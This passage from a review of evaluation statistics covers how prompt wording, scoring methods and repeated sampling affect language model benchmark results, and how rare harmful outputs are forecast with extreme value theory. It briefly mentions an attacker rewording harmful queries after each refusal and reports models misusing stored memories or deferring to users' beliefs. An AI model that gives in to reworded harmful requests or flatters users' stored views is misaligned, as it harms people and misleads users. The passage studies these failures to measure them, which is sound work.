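All four 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero, but that does not rule out a real effect. Jev's interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. Each prompt had only one rewrite, which had to keep the two options in their original order. Li and colleagues say their result does not cover arbitrary rewording. They did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5 in this check, although both were in the main study.

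*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing up a fear of deep water when the user asks for ocean documentaries. When the queries in 50 cases were paraphrased, the rate of irrelevant memory use went from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 70 to 64 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Each case counts for 2 percentage points, so even the largest change is a net difference of four cases. The study also measured how often models deferred to a user's stored beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro's score on this measure was stable only because the model failed by deferring in every case, with either wording.

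The tasks may partly explain why these results differ from the benchmark results. Both of these tests measure a general tendency, such as putting living beings before property, which probably depends more on what a request is about than on its exact words. A model's answer to a hard exam question, however, can depend on a small difference in probability between two options.

### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

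Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the format of the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities the model gives the answer options. This can misjudge a model that would express its answer in another form. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when a language model read the full responses and compared them with the correct answers.

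Model rankings also became more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, it was 0.96 with either method because the automatic scorer already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions.

This criticism applies less to the tests by Lunardi and Alkaeed and their colleagues. They also scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, but they reworded only the question and kept the answer format fixed. Navarro Carranza found drops of 6 to 7 points on ARC-Challenge, where Hua and colleagues found almost no change with a better scorer. This may be because Navarro Carranza rewrote the questions, while Hua and colleagues changed only the text around them.

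Better scoring also does not remove sensitivity on single questions. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73 per cent of questions overall, but for only 52 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the other 27 per cent of questions overall, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under another, even though it always output its most probable next word. Hua and colleagues regard their results as evidence that templates matter little. The study can support both that conclusion and sensitivity on single questions, because gains and losses on different questions can cancel in an average.

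| Test | Average or ranking | Single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2's accuracy varied by 0.5 points (standard deviation) | Correctness changed on 14% |
| Hua and colleagues, MATH | Rank correlation of 0.96 between templates | Correctness changed on 32% |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Rank correlation above 0.9 with the original wording | More than one answer on 15–30% |
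| Alkaeed and colleagues | 83–93% of rewrites left the answer unchanged | Correctness changed on 15–37% |

When each answer is either right or wrong, the share of questions that a model gets right with some wordings and wrong with others equals its accuracy with the best wording of each question minus its accuracy with the worst. For the questions graded by people in Hua and colleagues' study, that gap is 27 percentage points, well within the range that Alkaeed and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, since a test with more wordings has more chances to find a change. But the two studies have similar results on this measure, even though Hua and colleagues call prompt sensitivity largely an artefact and Alkaeed and colleagues treat it as a clinical risk. A company choosing between two models can rely on the stable rankings, but someone who asks a single medical question may still get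 a wrong answer because of how they phrased it.

### Chance in a worst-of-eleven score

Suppose a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with every phrasing of a question, so that wording makes no difference. If it gets one try at each of eleven phrasings, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-0.9^{11}\approx0.69.$$

Its expected worst-of-eleven score is therefore 0.31, and its best-of-eleven score is practically 1. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the model was extremely sensitive to wording.

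More tries per phrasing reduce the error slowly. With ten tries per phrasing, the lowest of the eleven success rates is expected to be about 0.73 for this model. With a hundred tries, it is about 0.85, still below the true value of 0.90, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that came out low by chance.

The same effect appears in published results where the wording did not change. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models the same prompt up to three times and counted a case as a failure if any response failed. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of irrelevant memory use rose from 32.0 per cent with one response to 50.5 per cent with two and 59.0 per cent with three.

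Counting this way can also change how models compare. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31 per cent of responses and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14 per cent. But GPT-5.6 Sol did so at least once in four tries on 35 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek on 36 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made the same choice each time it received the same prompt, while DeepSeek's choice varied more, so repeating the prompts revealed many more cases.

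The same caution applies to RobustAlpacaEval's range. If eleven scores follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.59 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest is equally far above it. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points across the wordings of a request. From these figures alone, one would expect a worst score of about 4 per cent and a best score of about 54 per cent, not far from the actual 9 and 55. The range therefore adds little information beyond the standard deviation, and neither shows how much the score would vary if the model answered the same wording eleven times.

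A tester can measure that directly by running the original wording eleven times and comparing its worst score with the worst score across rewordings. The tester can also choose the worst phrasing using half of the tries and score it on the other half. In the example above, that score would average 0.90, because the bad luck that led to the choice does not carry over.

Hua, Lunardi and Alkaeed and their colleagues always took the model's most probable output instead of sampling at random. This removes chance from the responses but can exaggerate small effects. If a model gives 51 per cent probability to the right option and 49 per cent to a wrong one, a rewording that moves two points from the right option to the wrong one changes the recorded result from right to wrong. For people who receive randomly sampled answers, the model's accuracy on that question would fall by only two points.

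### What a test without failures shows

The earlier limit of about 1 per cent for 300 phrasings without a failure is one case of a general formula. If a model handles $n$ independently drawn phrasings without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit $u$ on its failure rate satisfies

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To get an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, a developer needs to test about 3,000 phrasings and find no failures. If one phrasing in 300 fails, the limit is about 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if none fail. A failure rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable for a translation tool, but it means about 1,000 failures in 100,000 requests.

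The calculation assumes 300 independent draws. Thirty requests with ten paraphrases each also make 300 prompts, but if a model tends to handle either all the paraphrases of a request or none, the test provides little more information than 30 draws, for which the limit is 9.5 per cent.

The test phrasings may also leave out wordings that occur in use. Suppose all 300 come from one paraphrase generator, and 10 per cent of real prompts have wordings that it never produces. If the model fails on up to 1 per cent of the other prompts, and could fail on all of these, its failure rate in use could be as high as $0.9\times1+10=10.9$ per cent.

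With one response per phrasing, the test cannot show how failures are distributed either. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time on every phrasing is as likely to pass as one that always fails on 1 per cent of phrasings, but the second is much worse for the people who use those phrasings.

### Forecasting rare failures

A popular model receives far more prompts than any test contains, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from a small test set. They estimated each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether a response was bad. A query that got an acceptable response might still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one, and a count of failures would miss this.

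Let $Q(n)$ be the probability level that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. One query in 10,000 should then exceed $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 should exceed $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7 per cent.

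The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It applies if the highest probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits for extremes. The test set must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where this holds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small, and that a fit to ten values is sensitive to which queries are in it.

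The forecast also requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it, so the queries for one substance are in effect many wordings of similar requests. They then randomly split these queries into test and deployment sets. An attacker who rewords the query after each refusal would violate the same-distribution requirement, as would a new group of users who write differently.

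Misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across a wider range of settings, including test sets of only 100 queries, the share was 72 per cent. The average error in these settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword because this takes little computation, but a model can give harmful instructions in many other words.

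*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory directly to paraphrases, to forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a risk above some threshold. If one prompt in 10,000 is above the threshold, for example, the chance for 5,000 new prompts is $1-0.9999^{5000}$, or about 39 per cent. The data are 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, or 7,725 prompts in all. The paper uses a random 30 per cent of these for estimation and the other 70 per cent to represent later use.

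A random split over individual prompts puts paraphrases of almost every request on both sides. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given request fall in the larger part is about one in 7,500. The forecasts are therefore for new wordings of familiar requests from the same source, and their success is little evidence that they would succeed on new requests or on wordings that people write themselves.
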